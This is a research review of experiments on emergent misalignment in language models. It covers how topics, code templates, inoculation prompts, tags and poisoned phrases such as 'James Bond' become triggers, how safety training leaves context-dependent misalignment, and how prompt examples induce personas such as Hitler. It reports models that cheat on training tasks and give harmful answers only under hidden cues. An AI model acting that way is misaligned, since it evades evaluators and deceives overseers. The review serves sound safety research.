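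They tested each model on pairs of questions that differed only in a reference to fish or the sea. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. Both rates were zero for the ordinary versions of these questions. The team excluded answers that were recipes or focused on food, so harmful food advice does not explain the difference.

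The maritime question mentions neither fish nor food, so exact words probably don't explain the result. But with 100 answers per question, 4.3% is only about four answers. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even at the 10% mixture. And in these data the subject perfectly predicted whether a recipe was poisoned, so training strongly favoured relying on it. The experiment shows that a subject can become a trigger under those conditions, but not that it would otherwise.

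### Format: insecure code and a template

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code data with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions themselves had nothing to do with code.

| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Code template, 20% insecure code | Code template, 90% insecure code |
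|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Adding conversations to the data almost eliminated misalignment under ordinary prompts, even when they made up only a tenth of the mixture. Under the template, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned with 20% insecure code as with 90%. On some questions, more insecure code led to fewer misaligned answers. One was about what the model would wish for, and the pattern held over six training runs at each of three mixtures.

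The team also tried placing each question inside the code of a small web application, asking for the answer as the value of a variable, or adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Each of these raised misalignment, but in GPT-4o the note had a smaller effect than the templates. Mentioning programming is therefore enough to have some effect, and code-like layout seems to add to it. However, the templates also contain more code than the note, so they may just be a stronger reminder of programming.

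A cue can be less obvious than layout or subject. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model trained on a data mixture that included bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain "as if I'm a complete beginner". The request mentions neither security nor computers, but it presumably resembles how people who ask for security advice write.

### Wording: prompts with the opposite meaning

The original work on emergent misalignment found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and again found almost none under ordinary prompts. But when they framed the questions as material for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned across seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The test prompt included the statement that the answer "does not intentionally contain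 errors", whereas users in the training data had asked for deliberate flaws. The classroom setting therefore mattered more than what the user was asking for. A fixed trigger sentence can't explain the result, because the training requests varied in wording. In GPT-4o, however, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

Inoculation prompting produced stranger triggers, which share little with the training prompt except that they tell the model what it is. The team trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt that Tan and colleagues had used, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment returned under that prompt, but also under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and a prompt for a direct, honest assistant. It was especially common under a prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. None of these harmless prompts had the same effect on the original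 model or on one trained on secure code.

A more detailed test used data designed to give a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. The data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers fit his biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer between start and end markers. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for those markers. The team trained ten further models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the markers but no system prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of answers.

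Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, although it means the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, but its rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the model. It also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so its effect can't be due only to words it shares with the inoculation prompt. The markers remained necessary throughout, so the trigger was the layout and system prompt together.

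The result with the opposite instruction rules out a trigger that depends on what the prompt asks the model to do. The trigger could still depend on the prompt's topic, because a sentence that forbids unexpected characters is still about unexpected characters. The result therefore doesn't show that these models respond only to words.

Another inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might have, gave quite different results. Repeating it brought the Hitler persona back 90% of the time, but deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" prevented this. Some paraphrases still worked, including one about a personal inquiry and "a notable figure from the 20th century". The meaning of the full instruction mattered more than the number of shared words. The same data and base model can therefore produce a loose trigger or a precise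 one, depending on the prompt used in training.

### Triggers in data without harmless examples

In the fish and code experiments, harmless examples without the cue could teach a model when not to misbehave. Saxena (2026) left out such examples in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, training three models only on harmful advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer within start and end tags. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, first without the instruction and then with it.

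| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.3% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 1.3% / 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.3% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.3% |

A trigger can therefore form without contrast in the training data, at least for medical advice. The instruction became a trigger even though it was in every training prompt and so couldn't help predict the right answer. *Chunky Post-Training* left this case open, because its incidental cues did help.

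Behaviour learned from financial advice remained less confined. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are too common in general knowledge to isolate. A simpler explanation may be that one of the eight test questions, which asks how to make a quick buck, is close to the training subject. In Llama, the instruction changed the result by only 7.5 points, about as little as the session number did when Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model on similar advice.

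Saxena also reworded the instruction for Qwen. The original produced 21.8% misaligned answers, "Wrap your entire response between" the two tags produced 11.2%, and a bare instruction to use the tags produced 10.0%. In a second version, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". At test, that phrase produced 17.5% misaligned answers and "it quacks like a duck" produced 23.8%. All the figures for this version match multiples of 1.25% after rounding, which suggests about 80 answers per phrase, although the stated procedure was 400. If so, the two phrases differ by five answers.

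These tests show that the exact sentence is not needed to trigger the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the models respond to meaning. Every variant keeps either the tags or the word "duck". Each one also makes the model open its answer much as it did in training, so the model could partly be responding to the opening it has just written. A request to enclose the answer in square brackets would be a better test, because it has a similar meaning but shares no tags.

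A LessWrong post, *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, shows that training can tie broad misalignment to a prompt while the narrow behaviour still appears without it. The post describes models trained on bad medical advice under strange system prompts. With those prompts, the models were as misaligned as models from ordinary fine-tuning, but without them they were almost as well behaved as usual on non-medical subjects. They gave bad answers to new medical questions with or without the prompts.

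The toy model of conditionalisation can explain this if the medical subject is also a cue. Training then divides the rise of 8 in *z* equally among the general tendency, the system prompt and the subject. The activation rate is 79% (*z* = 1.3) with either cue alone and 21% with neither. A medical question supplies one cue even without the system prompt. The same reasoning could explain why, in Riché and Warncke's experiments, a chess-player prompt partly confined emergent misalignment but not the bad medical advice.

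### Parts of a trigger

Deliberate backdoors allow more exact tests, since researchers know the trigger and can test its parts separately. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify short texts, such as film reviews. They inserted "James Bond" into a small share of the examples and changed the label. They then measured how often a phrase produced the wrong label. Names that were not in the poisoned data produced it about 20% of the time, so only rates above that count as activation.

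The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. Some versions also learned other two-word triggers, either close to "James Bond" or further from it in the model's numerical representation of words.

| Phrase in the text | Trained on "James Bond" only | Close triggers added | Distant triggers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
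| One word between the names | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Two words between | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| Twenty words between | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

With the single trigger "James Bond", each name had some effect on its own. If their effects on the log-odds simply added up, both together would give a rate of about 67%. The rate was 87% when the names were adjacent but 44% when they were twenty words apart, hardly more than for one name. The model had therefore learned something about the combination as well as the separate words. Reversing the names to "Bond James" also weakened the effect considerably.

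Training with close variants, such as "Jim Bar", made the trigger far less dependent on position. Distant variants had no such effect, so the extra poisoned examples alone cannot explain the change. The result resembles Riché and Warncke's finding that varied wording in training lets a behaviour spread. The effect depends on similarity as the model represents it, which may combine spelling, typical use and meaning. For example, "Bar" is near "Bond" in the model's word vectors, although the two words are not synonyms.

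### Similar questions in different contexts

The same kind of similarity can lead a model to repeat harmless behaviour in contexts where it does harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in context. Some answers advised researchers to keep their data so that others could check the results. Others selected farm animals for breeding based on their sex, or described animals leaping from cliffs. The team then asked the models similarly constructed questions about app users' private data, fairness between men and women, and human safety.

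After training, the models' rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about privacy. It rose less on physical safety, especially in the Llama models, which had already done badly there. Training on one subject mostly did not affect answers about the others, and scores on general alignment tests hardly changed. This narrowness is partly inevitable, because a model can choose by sex only when a question offers that choice.

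To test whether the trigger depends on exact words, the team had another model paraphrase the privacy questions with as little shared vocabulary as possible. They also removed the twenty input words that most increased the probability of the harmful response. Both changes lowered the misalignment rate but left it well above the original model's. Paraphrases that kept the twenty words generally produced rates closer to that of the original questions. Particular words therefore strengthen the trigger, but it still works without them. The paraphrases kept each question's goal and constraints, and may have kept much of its structure too.

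Bakman and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. For a single layer, a change in weights of $\Delta W$ shifts the output for an input *h* by $h\,\Delta W$, so two questions with similar *h* should undergo similar shifts. To measure the average shift at layer *ℓ*, they compared activity at the last token of each training question before and after fine-tuning:

$$s^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{h}^{\ell}_{\text{last}}(x) - h^{\ell}_{\text{last}}(x)\big]$$

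In the original model, privacy questions resembled research-data questions almost as closely as research-data questions resembled one another, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. The same held for the other two pairs of subjects. Adding $s^{\ell}$ to the original model's activity while it read the test questions produced far more misaligned answers than adding random vectors did, even without fine-tuning. The team also made training questions less similar to test questions during fine-tuning by subtracting the average test-question activity. In most settings this substantially reduced misalignment, while the models still learned most of the training task.

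This is the most direct evidence that internal similarity between prompts causes behaviour to spread. It does not separate format from meaning, because the team wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions in structure. The team saw a similar effect with 391 questions from a public dataset that ask which option to prefer or avoid, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these led to more unfair answers about which job applicants to avoid than training on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

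### One behaviour as the cue for another

A prompt can also trigger a behaviour that does not appear in it, because the model has learned to associate that behaviour with something else. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two habits, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third is an alien who studies quantum computing to conquer humanity.

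The documents alone did not produce either habit in the models. The team then used system prompts that asked for only one habit, such as a strong preference for owls, and measured how often the other appeared. The acacia preference appeared in 56% of answers about favourite trees, the goal of conquest in 47% of answers about goals, and the hostility to friendship in 45% of answers about troubles with friends. Without the documents, the same prompts never produced these habits. The rate still depended on the prompt's wording. The alien's goal appeared 62% of the time when the prompt called the model "deeply fascinated" by quantum mechanics, but 21% when it called quantum mechanics the model's "strongest interest".

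Fine-tuning a model on the first habit can bring out the other even when the prompt doesn't name the first, so the effect isn't simply the word "owl" bringing to mind the acacias that the documents had mentioned alongside it. The team trained the models to say that owls were their favourite animal, then asked about trees in a prompt that didn't mention owls. Across the three characters and two models, the other habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. When the team instead trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar habit, such as a preference for eagles or cats, the other habit appeared in at most 10% of answers.

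Links could form in two steps. When further documents connected recommending whisky as a present for classmates with hostility to friendship, training the model to talk like a duck led it to recommend whisky 64% of the time. No document described the duck style and the whisky together.

However, the documents do more than describe two habits side by side. The model that wrote them was told, for example, that preferring owls and acacias is "a marker of" the character, and that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The models trained on these documents may have learned an explicit rule, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily such links form from ordinary text.

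### What later training removes and what it leaves

If a behaviour depends on a cue, training on prompts without that cue may leave the dependence in place. Suppose that, in the toy model, training on insecure code has raised the general tendency *b* to 0 and the weight *w* of the code cue to 4, so the activation rate is 98% with the cue and 50% without it. Harmless conversations do not contain the cue, so training on them changes only *b*. When *b* has fallen to −4, the rates are 50% and 2%. At −10, they are about 0.2% and less than 0.01%. Both rates are now low, but the cue still adds 4 to the log-odds.

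Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. At the end, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the code template, about ten times the rate without it. That is around ten of 2,400 answers (800 from each of three models), mostly to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The later training had removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment as well, and what remained is much weaker evidence of a lasting trigger than the 22.3% in the mixed data. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some conditional misalignment remained after about 43,000 conversations.

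More misalignment remained in models from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment in chat-like tests to zero. Up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just replying. MacDiarmid's team called this context-dependent misalignment. It probably occurred because the safety training covered conversations but not agentic work. However, the two kinds of test differ in length, layout and subject, so the result doesn't show which of these differences the models respond to.

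Safety examples can prevent more misalignment if they include the cue. *ContextLift* copies half of the safety examples in the training mixture and adds a sentence from a randomly chosen harmful training prompt to each copy, but keeps the safe answer. With ordinary safety examples, a single sentence about the training subject was enough to revive misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. The altered copies cut misalignment rates under such a cue by more than three quarters, to 2.6% for security, 6.1% for law and 12.8% for medicine. The total amount of data stayed the same, and the models still learned the narrow task. This is good causal evidence that, at least in mixed data, the cue works because it appears only with harmful answers.

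The source of the training answers also matters. MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with supervised fine-tuning. In one setup, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, such as "Mars is the eleventh planet". They trained each model on either its own answers or another model's, then brought back the cue used in training.

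| Training data | Model | Misaligned with the cue, another model's answers | Misaligned with the cue, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers, longer prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers, longer prompt | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |

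Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers also removed all misalignment under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt or meant the opposite. The remaining misalignment appeared only under the exact inoculation prompt, so on-policy training narrowed the trigger as well as weakening it.

Training answers that are less probable for the model leave behind more conditional misalignment. A finer comparison suggests that this also holds for Qwen3-32B, which otherwise looks like an exception. The team collected wrong answers from five models and grouped them by how probable they were for the model being trained. From the most probable group to the second least probable, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% to 8.7% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen3-32B.

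Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the team deleted it from the same answers. The reasoning often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which could work like an additional inoculation. Including reasoning did not help with Qwen3-32B.

### Predictions of the three explanations

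Conditionalisation predicts that misalignment returns with cues from training, and that safe examples containing those cues prevent this. It also allows partial triggers and instructions with the opposite meaning to work, since these share many features with the original. But it does not specify which features will matter, so it can account only after the fact for the inoculation prompt that worked in reverse and the one that stopped working when a single word was missing. A constant pattern also cannot explain the on-policy results, because the prompt was the same whether the answers came from the model itself or from another. Explaining those results requires the further assumption that surprising answers cause more change.

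The Bayesian account supplies that idea, as it did for inoculation prompting. It also gives the best explanation of behavioural couplings, where evidence of one habit identifies a character and the model takes on that character's other habit too. Hahm and colleagues found that the link failed in one direction for Ducky, since training on hostility to friendship did not produce duck-like explanations. The account can explain this too, because those training answers were in an ordinary style, which is evidence against a talking duck.

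However, a prompt that calls the model honest should make a malicious speaker less likely, and in the inoculated models it had the opposite effect. The theory could explain this by assuming a speaker who turns malicious whenever a system prompt assigns it a role, but it gives no prior reason to assume that. It also can't explain context confusion, because advising scientists to keep their data is not a sign of bad character.

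The theory of a default persona explains less of these results. It measures the distance between system prompts, but the fishing-trip and road-trip prompts differ only in the user's question. In the recipe experiment, the same assistant gave both the safe and the poisonous answers, and nothing in the system prompt distinguished them, so the theory cannot explain why only one subject triggered misalignment. It might explain why honest-sounding role prompts revived misalignment in the inoculated models, if those prompts move the model away from its default in a similar direction to the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Measuring the persona vectors for both kinds of prompt before training would test this.

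## When a block of examples switches on a trained behaviour

A block of worked examples can contain several cues from training, including the layout of the questions, their subject and the style of the answers. It can also teach a behaviour to a model that was never fine-tuned on it, so any test of whether the block switches on a trained behaviour needs the model from before fine-tuning as a baseline.

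### How to measure activation

A block activates a trained behaviour if it raises the activation rate more in the fine-tuned model than in the original one. Let $B_1$ be the activation rate of the fine-tuned model and $B_0$ that of the original. Let *e* stand for the prompt with the block and ∅ for the same prompt without it. The measure is then

$$D = \big[B_1(e) - B_1(\varnothing)\big] - \big[B_0(e) - B_0(\varnothing)\big]$$

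Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Suppose a block raises the rate from 5% to 40% in the fine-tuned model and from 0% to 10% in the original. *D* is then 35 − 10 = 25 points. The block would have produced about 10 of the 35 points without fine-tuning, and the other 25 depend on the fine-tuning. With 100 answers in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for *D* runs from about 13 to 37 points, so a much smaller effect would be hard to detect.

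*D* can be positive even if the model hasn't learned to treat the block as a special cue. If the block had raised the original model's rate from 1% to 10%, it would have multiplied the odds of the behaviour by 11. Raising the fine-tuned model's rate from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by almost 13. The block would then have nearly the same effect on the log-odds in both models, and fine-tuning would mostly have raised the starting rate. Calculating the difference in log-odds as well as in rates is therefore useful. If the block adds far more to the log-odds in the fine-tuned model than in the original, it probably contains something the model learned to respond to in training.

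To find out what that is, researchers can vary the layout and the answers separately.

| Block before the question | What a rise in the fine-tuned model could come from |
|---|---|
| Training layout, answers that show the behaviour | Layout, content or both |
| Training layout, ordinary answers | Layout |
| New layout, answers that show the behaviour | Content |
| New layout, ordinary answers, same length | Any added text |

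The subject of the questions needs similar treatment, since questions in the training layout are often about the training subject too.

The original model is an imperfect control, because fine-tuning can change how well a model uses examples of any kind. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models translated less accurately than the originals when the prompt contained a closely related example. Putting randomly chosen examples in the training prompts made this worse. If harmful fine-tuning also weakens the use of examples, subtracting the original model's full response to the examples will underestimate how strongly they switch on the trained behaviour. A fairer control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless answers in the same layout, much like the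 secure-code models in research on emergent misalignment.

Malu and colleagues also devised a check for blind copying. They put a paraphrase of the test question in the block, shuffled the answers so that no question kept its own, and measured how closely the model's output matched an answer from elsewhere in the block. Models trained only with similar examples copied more than the others. The same check could show whether a block switches on a trained behaviour or only supplies words to copy.

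### Misaligned answers without fine-tuning

Even the original model, before any fine-tuning, can respond surprisingly strongly to a block of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI without fine-tuning them. They put 16 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports in the first user message, followed by an open-ended question on another subject. At least one model from each company gave misaligned answers, at rates of roughly 1% to 24% depending on the model and the examples, but some models gave none.

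With no examples in the prompt, the grader marked only one answer as misaligned. In that answer, Gemini 3 Pro suggested legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn, such as a motion-activated sprinkler. With 16 examples of harmful advice, the same model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Someone who fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and then found a rate of 20% after such a block might therefore attribute to the fine-tuning an effect that the examples can produce alone.

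The examples didn't have to be harmful. After 16 common misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only a small part of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. Two misconceptions were enough to make it suggest gambling one's savings at a casino as a way to get money quickly. Mixing in true answers rapidly shrank the effect. With three quarters of the examples false, the rate was 7.9%, and with half of them false it was 1.6%. A few errors in a real conversation should therefore have much less effect than the main experiment might suggest.

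Betley's team had earlier found that even 256 examples in the prompt did not cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Those examples were of insecure code, and Afonin and colleagues also found no effect from insecure code in four other models, so the choice of examples probably explains much of the disagreement. Given code examples, Qwen3 Max answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a Python program. Afonin's team suggests that code examples are too different in form from open-ended questions to affect the answers in other ways.

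The models often seemed to recognise that their answers were harmful. In a sample of 264 chains of reasoning that preceded misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In some, the model weighed safety against continuing the pattern of wrong answers, and chose to continue the pattern. Starting the prompt with "Prioritize Safety" cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 1.2%, while telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41.2%. Telling Grok 4 to prioritise the context made almost no difference, with its rate going from 7.7% to 7.3%. Still, the Gemini result suggests that much of the effect comes from following the user's apparent wishes rather than from a lasting change of character.

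### A persona from harmless facts

Examples can also lead to misaligned answers even when each one is true and harmless. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs based on facts about Hitler's life, like those in the weird-generalisation experiments. In a typical pair, the question is where the speaker was born and the answer is "I was born in Austria near the German border." They put varying numbers of these pairs in the context before a test question. Five test questions were about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, and five were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled each question 20 times for each number of pairs.

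Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after fifteen. This rate followed the S-shaped curve that the log-odds formula predicts. The model's alignment score on the open-ended questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of these were about AI and society, where the persona made little difference. Some identity questions were close to the facts in the block, so the open-ended questions are better evidence that the model took on a character rather than just completing a biography.

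Models differed in how readily they did this. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% on identity, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. But the ranking depended on the character. With examples based on the Terminator films and a prompt set in 1984, GPT-4.1 answered as the evil Terminator about 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% after more. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples.

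A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the result to nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless figures produced almost no misalignment, even when the model adopted them fully. With harmful figures, models voiced the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The content of the character therefore matters, and a long list of personal facts is unlikely to misalign a model simply by distracting it from its training.

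Not every set of training examples changes a model's persona when placed in a prompt. Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, taken from the original weird-generalisation datasets, and saw essentially no change. They suggest that a block of examples must point to a coherent character that is well represented in pretraining data. Yet fine-tuning on archaic bird names led models to answer as if they lived in the 19th century, so a suitable character must have been available. Perhaps each bird name is such weak evidence of that character that 90 in a prompt are too few, whereas fine-tuning can go over the same data several times.

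These failures could make the effect of fine-tuning easier to identify. Bird names and insecure code have little effect in an ordinary model's prompt, so if they strongly affected a model fine-tuned on similar data, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. The Hitler facts already have a large effect on the original model, so an experiment with them would have to separate that effect from the effect of fine-tuning.

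A model can even learn a backdoor, a response that depends on a trigger, from the prompt alone. Berczi and colleagues gave a model a prompt in which half the examples were Hitler facts inside start and end tags, and half were untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, but answered untagged ones more like the assistant. When the team tagged the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed.

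### Contrary examples in fine-tuned models

The same post also combines fine-tuning with example blocks. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data) and tested the versions saved along the way. Before the test question, they placed examples that contradicted the persona. In one example, the speaker is asked whether it wears glasses and replies that as an AI it has no physical form.

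After one or two epochs of fine-tuning, four or eight of these contrary examples made the model *more* likely to identify as Hitler. Larger numbers reduced the persona. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format, familiar from fine-tuning, first brings out the persona, and that the content of the answers outweighs the format as examples accumulate.

Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an example block switching on a trained behaviour. The answers didn't fit Hitler, so the model probably didn't learn the persona from them, and there is no obvious reason why the original GPT-4.1 would identify as Hitler after reading them. But the questions resembled the training data in subject as well as format, because both were about personal details. A block of cookery questions in the same layout would help to show whether the format was responsible.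 The rise appeared at only two block lengths in two versions from one training run, so it needs replication.

Contrary examples became less effective as fine-tuning continued. After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without a block of examples, and contrary examples recovered 68% of the alignment that fine-tuning had removed. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time without a block, and contrary examples recovered only 14%. The team attributes this to fine-tuning having raised the prior too far for the examples to overcome.

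A small calculation shows that this explanation is sufficient in principle. Suppose that the familiar format adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the persona once a block is present, and that each contrary example subtracts 0.15. These two numbers are invented, but the starting rates are measured.

| Contrary examples | Persona after two epochs | Persona after five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 99% |
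| 4 | 86% | over 99% |
| 8 | 77% | 99% |
| 16 | 50% | 98% |
| 32 | 8% | 79% |

The examples have the same effect on the log-odds in both versions, but they almost eliminate the persona in one and reduce it only slightly in the other. Their weaker effect after five epochs therefore doesn't show that the model had become less sensitive to examples, though *Contrast Matters* suggests it may have lost some sensitivity too. The recovery was measured for alignment, not identity, so these numbers illustrate the argument and are not fitted to the data.

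In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to show the Hitler persona only when a question had start and end tags. On tagged questions, the model identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Adding a block of examples whose answers described an ordinary AI assistant reduced this to 0% when the examples had the same tags, but raised it to 72% when they had none, so the difference must come from the tags.

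Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs about who is speaking in tagged and untagged conversations. That would explain why untagged examples failed to weaken the persona, but not why they strengthened it. A tagged question after a run of ordinary untagged answers may have cued the contrast the model learned in training. The rise could also be due to chance. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 25.

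The fall to 0% is much too large to be chance, but training may not explain all of it. In the experiment without fine-tuning, models also gave more weight to examples whose tags matched the question's. So even a model that had never seen the tags in training would give more weight to the tagged contrary examples.

### Whether models are only playing a part

A reader repeated the Hitler experiment with 15 question-and-answer pairs in a single user turn. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes described the kind of person the answers seemed to portray instead of answering as the character, which suggests that it treats the examples as a puzzle or a request for role-play. Berczi replied that the team had seen this too, and agreed that personas from example blocks are largely role-play. But he argued that the examples still select a persona, since many models also show the character's typical behaviour. Fine-tuning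 may differ in whether the model is "aware" that it is playing a character.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues examined this difference in *Personascope* (2026), a set of tests that measures a persona's effects on identity and values separately. They gave GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways. One version had 32 examples in its prompt, and another had a two-sentence system prompt. The other two were fine-tuned, one with tags and one without. All four introduced themselves as Voldemort, but they gave different answers when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

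- The version with examples refused to help.
- The version fine-tuned with tags suggested restrictive media laws and criminal charges.
- The version fine-tuned without tags suggested finding compromising secrets.
- The version with a system prompt suggested turning the public against the journalists, in a suitably grand style.

Across the wider tests, example blocks changed the model's values much less than its stated identity, so measured activation may depend on the questions asked. If an example block makes both the original and the fine-tuned model give their name as Voldemort, *D* will be near zero for questions about names. It could still be large for questions about journalists, because the fine-tuned model may answer as Voldemort would and the original may not.

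The system prompt matched or exceeded fine-tuning without tags on every measure of identity, so the results don't fit a simple division between shallow prompts and deep fine-tuning. The wording of the question also affects the results. Models with a persona tied to tags acknowledged playing a character in 95% of answers to a leading question, but in 45% of answers to a more open one. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for their main results.

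Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to look for a difference inside the model. These probes are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then had the model take on the characters through a system prompt, through up to 32 biographical examples with an empty system prompt, or through fine-tuning.

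With example blocks, system prompts and fine-tuning alike, the probe scored falsehoods the character believed higher than those it didn't. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap with 32 examples was about half as large as with a system prompt or fine-tuning. The team also ran the kinds of control that a test of activation needs, using neutral facts of the same length and facts shuffled from several other characters. Neither reproduced the gap, so the effect must have depended on the particular character the examples described.

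But fine-tuning did not make the model represent the falsehoods as true. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning on a character raised the scores of falsehoods that character believed by only 0.05, while in models with emergent misalignment, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them rose by 0.28. By this measure, fine-tuning on a historical character was also close to role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, their results are evidence against the view that role-play is specific to example blocks.

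### Example blocks that weaken the behaviour

Example blocks had the opposite effect in Tülu 3. In an appendix, Murray and colleagues tested whether examples in the prompt would strengthen the model's tendency to deny true claims about inventions, which it had learned from corrections of false claims. They wrote the examples as earlier turns between a user and the assistant, then asked about a true claim.

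One kind of block contained corrections from the training data, another contained helpful answers that accepted true claims, and others contained random conversations, some on related subjects and some not. The model made false denials less often with any of these blocks than with no examples. Corrections produced more denials than the other blocks did, as one would expect if the model followed the examples to some extent. But even ten corrections led to fewer denials than a single example of the right behaviour.

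This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any text resembling the training data will activate what the model learned from it, since the blocks of corrections matched the training examples in both layout and content. Murray and colleagues suggest that the earlier turns moved the prompt outside the training distribution, because the model had learned the habit from short questions with nothing before them. In terms of conditionalisation, appearing at the start of a conversation was a constant feature of the training context, and adding a block removed it.

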